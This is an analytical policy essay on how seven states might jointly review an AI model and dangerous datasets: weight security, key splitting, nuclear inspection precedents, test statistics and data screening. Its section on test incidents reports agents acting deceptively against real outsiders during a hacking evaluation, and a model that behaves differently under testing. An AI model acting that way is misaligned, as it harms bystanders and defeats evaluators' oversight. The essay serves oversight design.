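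A company with millions of customers may struggle to keep to such a limit, but a review body should find it easy. Ten reviewers who each took away a million words of answers a day would take about 60 megabytes in total. The limit could then be 100 megabytes a day, at which rate copying the weights would take about 27 years. A separate device has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controlled the computer holding the weights could turn off a limit set there. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so it works best alongside the guarded room.

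Compression weakens this protection, because a thief can shrink the file before sending it and accept a version that is slightly worse or awkward to use. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that compression designed for theft could make a model up to 16 times smaller with little loss. At 1 gigabyte a day, that would cut the transfer from 1,000 days to about 63. The thief might achieve less here, because the invented model already uses only one byte per parameter, and making it 16 times smaller would leave half a bit for each. If the thief made it only 8 times smaller, the transfer would take 125 days. A review body should plan for 63 days and assume that compression will improve.

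A thief can also avoid taking the weights by training another model on this model's answers, a method called distillation. One gigabyte of text contains roughly 250 million tokens, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay theft of the weights for years could still let out a large training set every day. The resulting model would probably be worse than the original in most ways, but it might reproduce a single dangerous skill. The data limit therefore needs to be combined with a check on what reviewers ask. The overseer's staff should do the checking, because the company would learn the secret tests if it did.

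### Splitting the key among seven states

If the weights do go to a shared facility, the review body should store them encrypted. A state that held the key alone could decrypt the model whenever it liked, or block a review by withholding the key. The states can instead divide the key so that, for example, any five of the seven can use it together but any four learn nothing about it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. For a 5-of-7 rule, a computer creates a polynomial with five coefficients, using the key as one and picking the other four at random, and gives each state a different point on its curve. Any five states can combine their points to work out the polynomial and therefore the key, but four points leave every possible key equally likely.

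Suppose each state has a 10% chance of losing its share to a thief and a 20% chance of refusing to provide it when a review needs it, and that all these events are independent. Under the 5-of-7 rule, a thief needs at least five shares. The chance of stealing exactly five is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², where 21 is the number of ways to choose five states from seven. Adding the much smaller chances for six and seven gives about 0.02%. Deadlock occurs if three or more states refuse, and the chance of that is about 15%. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the chance of theft is about 0.3% and the chance of deadlock about 3%.

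The assumption of independence is doubtful. Suppose three of the seven are close allies that keep their shares on a common network and always agree on whether to provide them. A thief who gets into that network obtains three shares at once, and a refusal by one of them is a refusal by all. Each state still has the same 10% and 20% probabilities as before, but the results change considerably:

| Rule | Theft, all independent | Theft, three allies linked | Deadlock, all independent | Deadlock, three allies linked |
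|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 3% | 12% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 15% | 22% |

A flaw that affects all seven states would be worse still. If they all stored their shares on the same model of device, and there was a 2% chance that a thief could break into every such device, the risk of theft would be at least 2% whether the rule required four shares or five. The choice between the two rules would then hardly matter. It would help more to require each state to use equipment from a different manufacturer, and to forbid allies from storing their shares together.

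The 5-of-7 rule seems the better choice for weights, because states can negotiate their way out of a deadlock but can't undo a theft. It also makes it harder for governments to combine their shares and take the model for themselves, a risk these figures don't include, because five would have to take part instead of four. To make deadlock less likely, the mandate could have each state provide its share once, at the start of a review, rather than before every test.

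However the states divide the key, encryption protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, a computer has to reassemble the key and decrypt the file, and anyone who controls that computer can then copy the decrypted weights. The states should therefore reassemble the key only inside a secure enclave, and program the enclave to erase the key and the decrypted weights when the test ends.

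## Testing a model so that rival states accept the result

Access to a model is only useful if the member states believe what the reviewers find. If the reviewers in the invented case report that the trillion-parameter model is safe, a rival of the host state may suspect that the company showed them a weaker one. If they report that it is dangerous, the host state may blame unfair questions or a badly configured test. Governments judge a procedure more fairly before they know whom the result will hurt, so the seven states should agree on the whole order of work in advance:

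1. The states write down the question and the result that would count as dangerous.
2. The reviewers confirm that they have the right model.
3. The experts agree on the tests and on how to grade them.
4. The reviewers run the tests and record everything.
5. A second team, with members from other states, repeats the tests that matter most.
6. Any reviewer who disagrees writes down why.
7. The experts sign a finding that answers the original question.

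The states need a more precise question than "Is this model dangerous?", because each could read the same result differently. They could ask whether the model, with its refusals removed, completes more than 20% of an agreed set of hacking tasks using $1,000 of computing per task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a group of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining exactly what a test measures, stating what it leaves out, and justifying the link between the tasks and the real world. The states should spend most of their time on that link. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states could verify beyond doubt that a model scores below a limit and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger.

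*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three main difficulties in testing another state's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. Nuclear scientists have worked on similar problems since the 1990s.

### Measuring secret plutonium

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to put plutonium from weapons programmes under international inspection. Some of the plutonium was still in classified forms, and inspectors using ordinary instruments would have learned details that could help someone design a weapon.

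*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes equipment for inspecting classified plutonium that both sides had to trust. The host had to be sure that it would reveal nothing beyond the agreed answer, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to give that answer regardless of what was in the container. Each side's obvious remedy makes the other more suspicious, because an inspector who opens the machine to check it could plant a recorder, and a host left alone with it afterwards could alter it.

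The engineers' solution was an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. Operators put a sealed container into a shielded detector, which counted neutrons and measured the energy of gamma rays. A computer calculated the plutonium's mass and composition. Lights then showed whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether the mass was above an agreed amount. The computer had no hard drive and kept its measurements only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone intruded during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power.

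The thresholds have to stay fixed for the barrier to keep the mass secret. An inspector who could choose a new threshold each time could narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the possible range with just ten yes-or-no answers.

The machine also had an open mode, meant to convince the inspectors. In this mode, it displayed all the data when the plutonium was not secret. The measuring computer received no signal about which mode was in use, so the host could not easily program it to cheat only on secret items.

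American engineers demonstrated prototypes in 1999 and 2000, and used the second to measure a real weapon component during a visit by a Russian delegation. A Russian laboratory in Sarov later built its own system. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports on three days of tests there in June 2009. The operators measured plutonium samples of 1 and 3.5 kilograms, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time, and the system shut down properly when the operators opened a door during a secret measurement or switched off the power.

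The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area and watch videos of the tests each afternoon. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe in *AVNG Authentication Features* how they checked that the videos were genuine. Every morning they gave the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned the operators and asked them to wave at the camera. They also chose which sample the Russians would measure next.

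The Sarov tests did not include a real secret object. The operators tested the secure mode by filling in a groove on an ordinary container so that the system would treat the contents as secret. Langner and colleagues reported that the American prototypes had intermittent faults only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see the diagnostic data. Inspectors also had to check the equipment with unclassified samples, which could be quite unlike the secret ones.

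The hardest problem was authenticating the instruments, which the engineers had faced from the start. Thomas Shea, the former head of the IAEA's office for the initiative, still listed it as unresolved at a 2014 seminar, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account by VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. Whatever one party does to check an instrument may make the others trust it less. The initiative ended in 2002 after six years and 98 joint events, by the count in *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). New administrations in Washington and Moscow declared it a success but never negotiated the agreements that would have put it into use.

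Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain may not help it to acquire any, so the two countries designed a barrier without using weapons secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes it as a fairly cheap, battery-powered device made of standard electronic parts. It checks only whether the proportion of plutonium-239 is above a threshold. Engineers tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the calculation, and tested it again on reference samples in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but the two governments call it a research tool and expect it to be difficult to use in a real inspection.

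They also did not solve what they call the initialization problem, which is how inspectors can know that an item is what the host claims before they start to monitor it. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons establishment, Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the containers were made. The inspectors left without knowing how a dishonest host might remove material, and they had no plan for a host that tried to fool the detector.

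### What carries over to a model

A secure enclave can act as an information barrier for a model. The company must be sure the enclave will not leak the weights, and the other states must be sure nobody has programmed it to score the model as harmless.

Reviewers can copy the nuclear engineers' open mode. Each of the seven states could download a model whose weights are public, run the agreed tests on its own computers, and then run the same tests on that model in the enclave. If the scores match, the states have good reason to trust the enclave with the secret model. They should choose the public model at random on the day, so nobody can prepare for it. This check is better than the nuclear one because a public model usually works much like a secret one.

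The initialization problem is also partly easier, because a hash identifies one exact set of weights and nothing similar exists for plutonium. Reviewers could check whether the company's customers use that model by sending the same questions to the public service and to their own copy. But a model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Reviewers would need many questions, or settings that remove the randomness, to tell whether a difference in answers came from a different model or from chance.

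In other ways, models are harder to test than plutonium. A model may behave better than usual if it detects a test, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whoever measures it. AI experts also have no agreed list of the properties that distinguish dangerous models, as physicists had for weapons plutonium. A yes-or-no answer also hides too much. If the limit is 20%, models scoring 1% and 19% both pass, although the second might cross the limit after a little more training. The barrier should therefore hide the weights and the test questions but show the score to all seven governments.

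### What a test can't confirm

A flawless test reveals nothing about a model that the company didn't submit. Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, divide the wider problem into four goals:

- The declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a test score below a limit.
- The owners of known data centres have accounted for how they use them.
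- Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

The review body's tests serve the second goal, and the hash helps a little with the first. A state that suspects the company of keeping a stronger model in another building also needs the other two goals to be met.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, and each could in principle be enough to verify compliance, so a flaw in one would not ruin the system. But until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably circumvent the three layers that depend on hardware. The three that depend on people need much less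 preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

Interviews are therefore a sensible place for the review body to start. Reviewers could ask several engineers separately which version of the model customers use and whether a more capable one exists, and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, so most of their hardware checks would miss a small team that gives an existing model a dangerous skill.

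*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) looks for methods that could work between the two countries. It describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the invented case, these might correspond roughly to visits by reviewers, a matching hash, and monitoring devices in the company's data centre. The paper also covers how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and how to develop methods that both countries trust. According to the paper, the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and companies. Joint development seems the most promising part, since the Americans in 2009 trusted the Russian machine largely because they had helped to specify it.

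### Secret questions

Keeping test questions secret protects against cheating and also against accidents, since a developer that collects training text from the internet may include published questions without noticing.

Since 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has used secret knowledge to test Anthropic's Claude models for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. To protect nuclear secrets, it gives Anthropic only general measurements and advice, and the company does not publish the results. The two have also developed a filter to detect worrying questions. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish these from ordinary questions about, say, nuclear medicine, and Anthropic used the list to generate artificial examples. In an early test, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful examples and flagged none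 of the harmless ones.

This works because the agency and the company are in the same country, and the company accepts the agency's judgement. A rival state would have no reason to accept it. Instead, each of the seven states could contribute 100 questions, and the overseer would draw 40 at random from each set, for a total of 280. No government would know in advance which of its questions the reviewers would use. The overseer could also compare the model's results on each state's questions. If the model solves 30% of the other states' questions but almost none of the host's, someone may have shown the host's questions to the company.

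### Joint tests by national institutes

National institutes have already practised testing models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

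The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the second looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. The same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI names participants from every member except the United States.

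These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they produced no finding that any government had to accept. The network's most recent major result is the guide of July 2026. A review body would benefit from its advice to use the same grading for every model, let testers adjust their prompts to bring out each model's best performance, record every adjustment, and check automatic grades against human ones. But the guide leaves out the topics rival states would probably argue about most: how to interpret results, most of the special problems of testing agents, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave.

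Members of the network also pursue their own interests. The US standards agency NIST (2026) wrote that its testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. That is normal among allies. But neither China nor Russia is a member, so the network's exercises are not evidence that rivals could agree.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the reviewers give the model 300 chances to do something forbidden, and it never does. If it failed 1% of the time, the probability of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this limit.

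A failure rate just below 1% might be acceptable for a model with a few hundred users, but if customers put the model in the same situation a million times a day, it could fail almost 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 300 times reveals little about how the model handles other questions.

Chance can also make two honest teams disagree. Suppose the model solves 12 of 100 tasks for one team and 20 of 100 for another. If the teams drew their tasks separately and the true success rate was the same for both, a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time. With 400 tasks per team and the same percentages, a gap that large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

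The teams can learn more by using the same tasks. Suppose that, of 100 shared tasks, the model solved 10 only for the second team and 2 only for the first. If each of those 12 successes was equally likely to go to either team, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the likely explanation would be that the second team prompted the model better. For a dangerous ability, the higher score should count if the record shows that it is genuine, because a thief or customer could use the better method too.

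Running many tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The states should decide beforehand which tests can justify a restriction and require the second team to repeat any test that flags the model.

Reviewers will still disagree on some points. A dissenting reviewer should identify the disputed step, such as the choice of tasks or the grading, and name the evidence that would settle it. The other reviewers may reply to the dissent but not edit it. The finding should give the hash of the model, the original question, the scores with their margins of error, and any dissent.

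### Tests that cause incidents

Testing a model can itself do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 during a routine hacking test that compared two simulated computer networks. Seven models tried to solve a hacking task over 122 runs. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

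In 10 of the runs, models acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation, sometimes by deceiving them. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases harm was avoided only because outsiders were cautious. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

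AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

The 10 runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. An evaluator therefore can't treat them as 10 separate observations of how often models misbehave.

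A host state might dismiss such behaviour by arguing that the model thought everything was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation by replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The seven states should adopt that rule before testing, since the host would be unlikely to agree to it after a bad result.

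AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and changes to test design, which allowed most testing to resume around 1 October. That was about two months after the alarm, so a similar pause would take up all of a 30-day review. AISI (2026) later wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

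A review body should therefore keep its tests offline and store local copies of the tools that models need. If a test requires the internet, the overseer should approve a short list of permitted addresses, and someone with the power to stop the run should watch it. A person should also solve each task by the intended route first, to confirm it is possible. The overseer should investigate any incident, because the reviewers would otherwise be judging their own work. AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

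The mandate must also specify who pays if a test harms an outsider. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a company whose systems the model damaged might have nobody to sue. The OPCW's refusal of liability for leaks by its staff would be a bad precedent here, because the victims of a test never agreed to take part. The review body should compensate them and then recover the money from the model's holder if the holder misdescribed the model or its safeguards. If reviewers chose to connect the model to the internet, the body should bear the cost itself.

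The body could not pay for a major accident from its own budget, so the member states would have to guarantee the rest. The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects offers a precedent. When states launch an object together, the victim's state can claim the full amount of the damage from any one of them, and the launching states then divide the bill among themselves. A similar rule would give all seven governments a reason to ask about containment before the first test.

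## Reviewing dangerous datasets

Reviewers have to run a model to find out what it can do, but they can read a dataset directly. This makes a dataset easier to examine, but its contents are harder to keep secret. In the invented case, a reviewer who reads one of the 400 hazardous records may learn a step in making a virus more contagious, and neither a guarded room nor a limit on outgoing data can stop them from remembering it.

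Hazardous records can be very rare in a dataset, and a company that collected its data automatically may not know that it has any. Many datasets also contain personal information, such as patients' genomes, so data protection law may restrict the reviewers as well as the holder.

Some datasets are dangerous only when someone combines them or trains a model on them. A list of the software that each hospital runs is fairly harmless by itself, but combined with a list of flaws in that software, it shows attackers which hospitals are vulnerable. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design model, which was trained on public data and normally gave toxic molecules lower scores. When they reversed that setting, the model generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Someone reading the training data one record at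 a time would probably not have foreseen this. Reviewers may therefore have to train a small model on a suspicious dataset, test it and then delete it.

### Biological and chemical data

For chemicals, reviewers can start from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of weapons and their ingredients, though new molecules may not be on them. They have less guidance for biological data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance identifies which data is dangerous, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

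Pannu is one of the authors of a proposal to fill this gap. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them. Each level adds controls to those of the level below:

| Level | Data | Added controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Access logs, download limits, a stated purpose |
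| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Identity checks, physical security keys, hidden marks that trace leaks |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, and evade immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, work in a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more contagious, harmful or immune-evading than known natural ones | Screening before access, facial recognition |

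In a trusted research environment, scientists send their programs to the data, and only checked results leave. Several such systems already handle health records in Britain and the United States, though not for large AI training runs. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also keep the weights of any model trained there inside the environment.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write rules for both private and publicly funded laboratories. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues designed the system around American institutions, but they think it can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar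 rules. A shared review body could help by checking that its member states give the same data the same classification.

The levels rest on the assumption that models need dangerous data to acquire dangerous skills. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a model that predicts missing parts of proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The versions trained without viral proteins did worse on viral proteins and about as well on most tests with other proteins. The drop in performance was greater for larger models.

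In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and a score of 1 meant perfect agreement with laboratory results. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the largest model's average score on those proteins by 0.12. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the score for influenza's family barely changed. Withholding data may therefore protect much less against some viruses than others.

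Leaving viral data out of training is also easy to undo. Further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't make a published model safe just by withholding viral data. But the further training requires those data, which is a good reason to control access to any that are not yet public. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some viral families, the models got worse mainly on those families, so data on other viruses did not make up for the loss.

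Controlling the data also has limits. Further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which nobody had withheld, closed 63% of the original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. All these tests measured skill with proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, so the levels are still partly guesswork.

Developers could also release two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a full one for trusted users, as Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted content under institutional supervision. It warns that scientists can share passwords, and that verifying someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

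### Software vulnerabilities

A record of an unfixed flaw in widely used software is dangerous immediately, but usually not for long. Once the maker has released a fix and most users have installed it, the record is useful mainly to defenders. Users can be slow to install fixes, however. In April 2017, a group published a tool that the NSA had used to exploit a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

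A large collection of old attack programs can stay dangerous longer than any single program in it, because a model trained on the collection may learn to attack new software.

Letting seven governments read a list of unpatched software flaws is risky because each could pass the flaws to its own hackers. The review body should first have a program compare the dataset with public catalogues of known flaws, so that people need to read only the entries that don't match. The overseer's staff could then report any new flaws directly to the software's makers. Security researchers often give a maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, and a mandate could set the same period. The mandate should also forbid member states from exploiting the flaws in the meantime, though each state would find it hard to check that the others obeyed.

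### Child sexual abuse material

Image datasets collected from the internet can contain pictures of child sexual abuse. Possessing such pictures is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions, so a reviewer who copies a dataset to inspect it may commit an offence.

The exceptions generally protect particular organisations or purposes. British law gives defences to the intelligence agencies and to Ofcom, which regulates online services. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assesses reported images under an arrangement with police and prosecutors. In the United States, online services must report such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that may keep them.

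A tester who gets an AI model to produce an abuse image has made that image. The British Home Office said in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that this prevented companies from testing or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not find out whether their safeguards worked.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers create a defence for testers whom they authorise. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence but does not vote on individual testers. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government named AI developers and the IWF as possible testers. It also promised an expert group to help prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted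 testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

Ministers have had the power to make the regulations under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* since 29 June. As of December 2026 they do not appear to have used it, so developers and charities can't yet rely on the new defence. The Act also creates an offence of possessing an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the offence does not appear to be in force in England and Wales yet.

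The completed defence would still be of limited use to an international body. It covers only British offences, so a reviewer could still break another member state's law. It is also limited to testing "technology", and a court might decide that reading a collection of images doesn't count. The review body should leave this material to an authorised national organisation, which could tell it how many illegal images the dataset contains and which records to remove.

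### Finding the hazardous records

If reviewers have a list of known hazardous items, a program can search a dataset for them without showing anyone the contents. It calculates a short number, called a digital fingerprint, for each item in the dataset and compares it with the fingerprints on the list. Cropping a picture completely changes its cryptographic hash, the type of fingerprint used to identify a model's weights, so image-matching systems often use fingerprints that stay similar after small changes. Biologists have comparable programs that find close relatives of a genetic sequence.

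British police have a database of millions of known abuse images. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds and receive an alert without seeing the image. The check can't find an image not yet in the database.

The same method works on AI datasets. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than 5 billion images that developers had used to train image generators. He used fingerprints to find 3,226 suspected abuse images, and child protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, which published the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year.

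To find unknown items, reviewers need a program that classifies the content itself. Ofcom's latest rules require large platforms to detect abuse images that have no fingerprint yet, though only in public posts, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Automated screening produces many false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a program recognises 95% of hazardous records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In the invented dataset, it would find 380 of the 400 hazardous records but also flag about 400,000 harmless ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by screening in two stages. They used a list of suspect terms to pick out documents, then had a small AI model judge only those. The second stage used an estimated 0.83%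 of the computing needed to train the main model.

If the list of terms in the invented case sent 2% of harmless records to the small model, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of those, only about 8,000 false alarms would remain. But if each stage caught 95% of the hazardous records that reached it, the two together would miss 39 of the 400.

Reviewers could instead read a random sample, which does not require them to know in advance what a hazard looks like. The chance that 10,000 random records include at least one hazardous one is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. To reach 95%, they would need about 300,000 records. A targeted sample can be much smaller. Suppose 380 of the 400 hazardous records are among the 2 million that mention viruses. The table assumes that reading a record takes two minutes and costs $100 an hour:

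| Sample | Chance of finding at least one | Hazardous records expected | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random records | 10% | 0.1 | 333 hours | $33,000 |
| 300,000 random records | 95% | 3 | 10,000 hours | $1 million |
| 16,000 records that mention viruses | 95% | 3 | 533 hours | $53,000 |

Reading the large random sample would take one person about six years and leave about 397 hazardous records undetected. If the reviewers found no hazardous records in the sample, they could say with 95% confidence only that the dataset contained fewer than about 400 of them. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset or to certify one as clean. A small random sample is still worth reading because it may reveal a kind of hazard that nobody thought to search for.

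The overseer could estimate how many hazardous records the reviewers miss by planting 100 harmless imitations in the dataset. If the reviewers find 80, they are probably missing about a fifth of similar real records.

A successful search creates a new danger by gathering most of the hazardous records in one place. In the two-stage example, only about 8,400 records would be flagged, 361 of them hazardous, and someone who read the whole collection might learn a complete method. The overseer should divide the collection among cleared readers so that nobody sees every step. Readers from the same state should not receive different steps of the same method, because their government could combine them.

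Readers who each see only part of a dataset are more likely to make mistakes, because a step can look harmless without the others. They could record what each part would help someone do, without copying its details. One member of the overseer's staff could then compare these notes and ask the readers to review the parts together only if the combination looked dangerous.

### Release, remove, restrict or destroy

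Releasing the dataset is reasonable if the reviewers find nothing dangerous or if the hazardous records are already easy to get. If the reviewers make a mistake, the public remains exposed to the danger because nobody can recall the copies.

Removing records is usually the best choice when the hazardous ones are few and can be separated from the rest. The invented dataset would lose only 0.001% of its contents, though scientists who study those records would lose what they need. Removal can also reveal which records are hazardous, because anyone with an older copy could compare the two versions and immediately find the 400 that are missing. If older copies exist, the holder could also remove several thousand harmless records to hide them, which would make the dataset slightly less useful to everyone else.

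Restricting access suits data that are both dangerous and valuable, such as measurements of how mutations help a virus evade vaccines. The restrictions hurt small laboratories most, because they can least afford the secure computing and paperwork. Scientists outside the member states might get no access at all. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build a shared research environment and user fees to help cover its running costs.

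Abuse images should be destroyed once the police have the evidence they need to identify the children and offenders, but scientific data should rarely be destroyed. The holder loses its property, future researchers lose the results, and nobody can check later whether the reviewers were right. Even then, another laboratory may be able to repeat the experiments. The mandate could require five of the seven states to approve destruction, after a second team has confirmed the finding.

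Many researchers object to restrictions on data, as some did to withholding details of the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012. They have practical reasons. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to human genetic data through committees, which can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block research the committee dislikes, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that appeals are difficult or impossible. Running a controlled archive also costs money for years and does less for a scientist's career than publishing the data openly.

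Delay would be most harmful during an epidemic. In January 2020, scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine designers started work within days. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials may not recognise such an outbreak in time. When the coronavirus genome was published, officials were still unsure how easily the virus spread between people. A review body could let any member state's health authority lift the restrictions on genome data for 30 days without first asking the other states.

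## Deciding what to publish

Once the reviewers have signed their findings, the review body must decide who may read which parts. Publishing everything could teach readers how to cause the harm the review was meant to prevent. If the body publishes only its decision, customers, rival developers and voters in seven states must take that decision on trust.

### Three versions of one report

The body can write the report in three versions. The closed annex, for cleared readers, contains the test questions, the flagged records and any intelligence. The member-state version, which goes to all seven governments, contains the findings, scores and reasoning but leaves out the sources. The public summary should give the decision, the question the reviewers set out to answer, the kinds of test they ran and any conditions the company must meet.

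The authors should write the public summary first and add to it to produce the other two versions. If they start from the secret text and delete passages, they will probably delete too much, because a cautious official can always find a reason to cut another sentence.

Anyone who wants to withhold an item should have to answer three questions in writing. What harm would follow from publishing it? How long would the danger last? Could a vaguer statement tell readers what they need to know? In the invented case, the answers might look like this:

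| Item | Harm from publishing it | How long the danger lasts | What the public could read instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 400 hazardous records | Someone could use it to make a virus more contagious | Decades | The dataset contained several hundred such records, and the holder removed them |
| A prompt that gets past the model's filters | Anyone could copy it | Until the company fixes the filters | Reviewers got past the filters within a day |
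| A virology score of 34%, with a limit of 20% | Thieves would learn how useful the model is | About 90 days | The score was above the limit |
| Training compute of 6 × 10²⁵ operations | Competitors could estimate the company's costs | A year or two | The figure was above the EU threshold |
| The reviewers finished three weeks late | Embarrassment only | No danger | The full fact |

The first row says "several hundred" because the exact number would help anyone who compared the cleaned dataset with an older copy.

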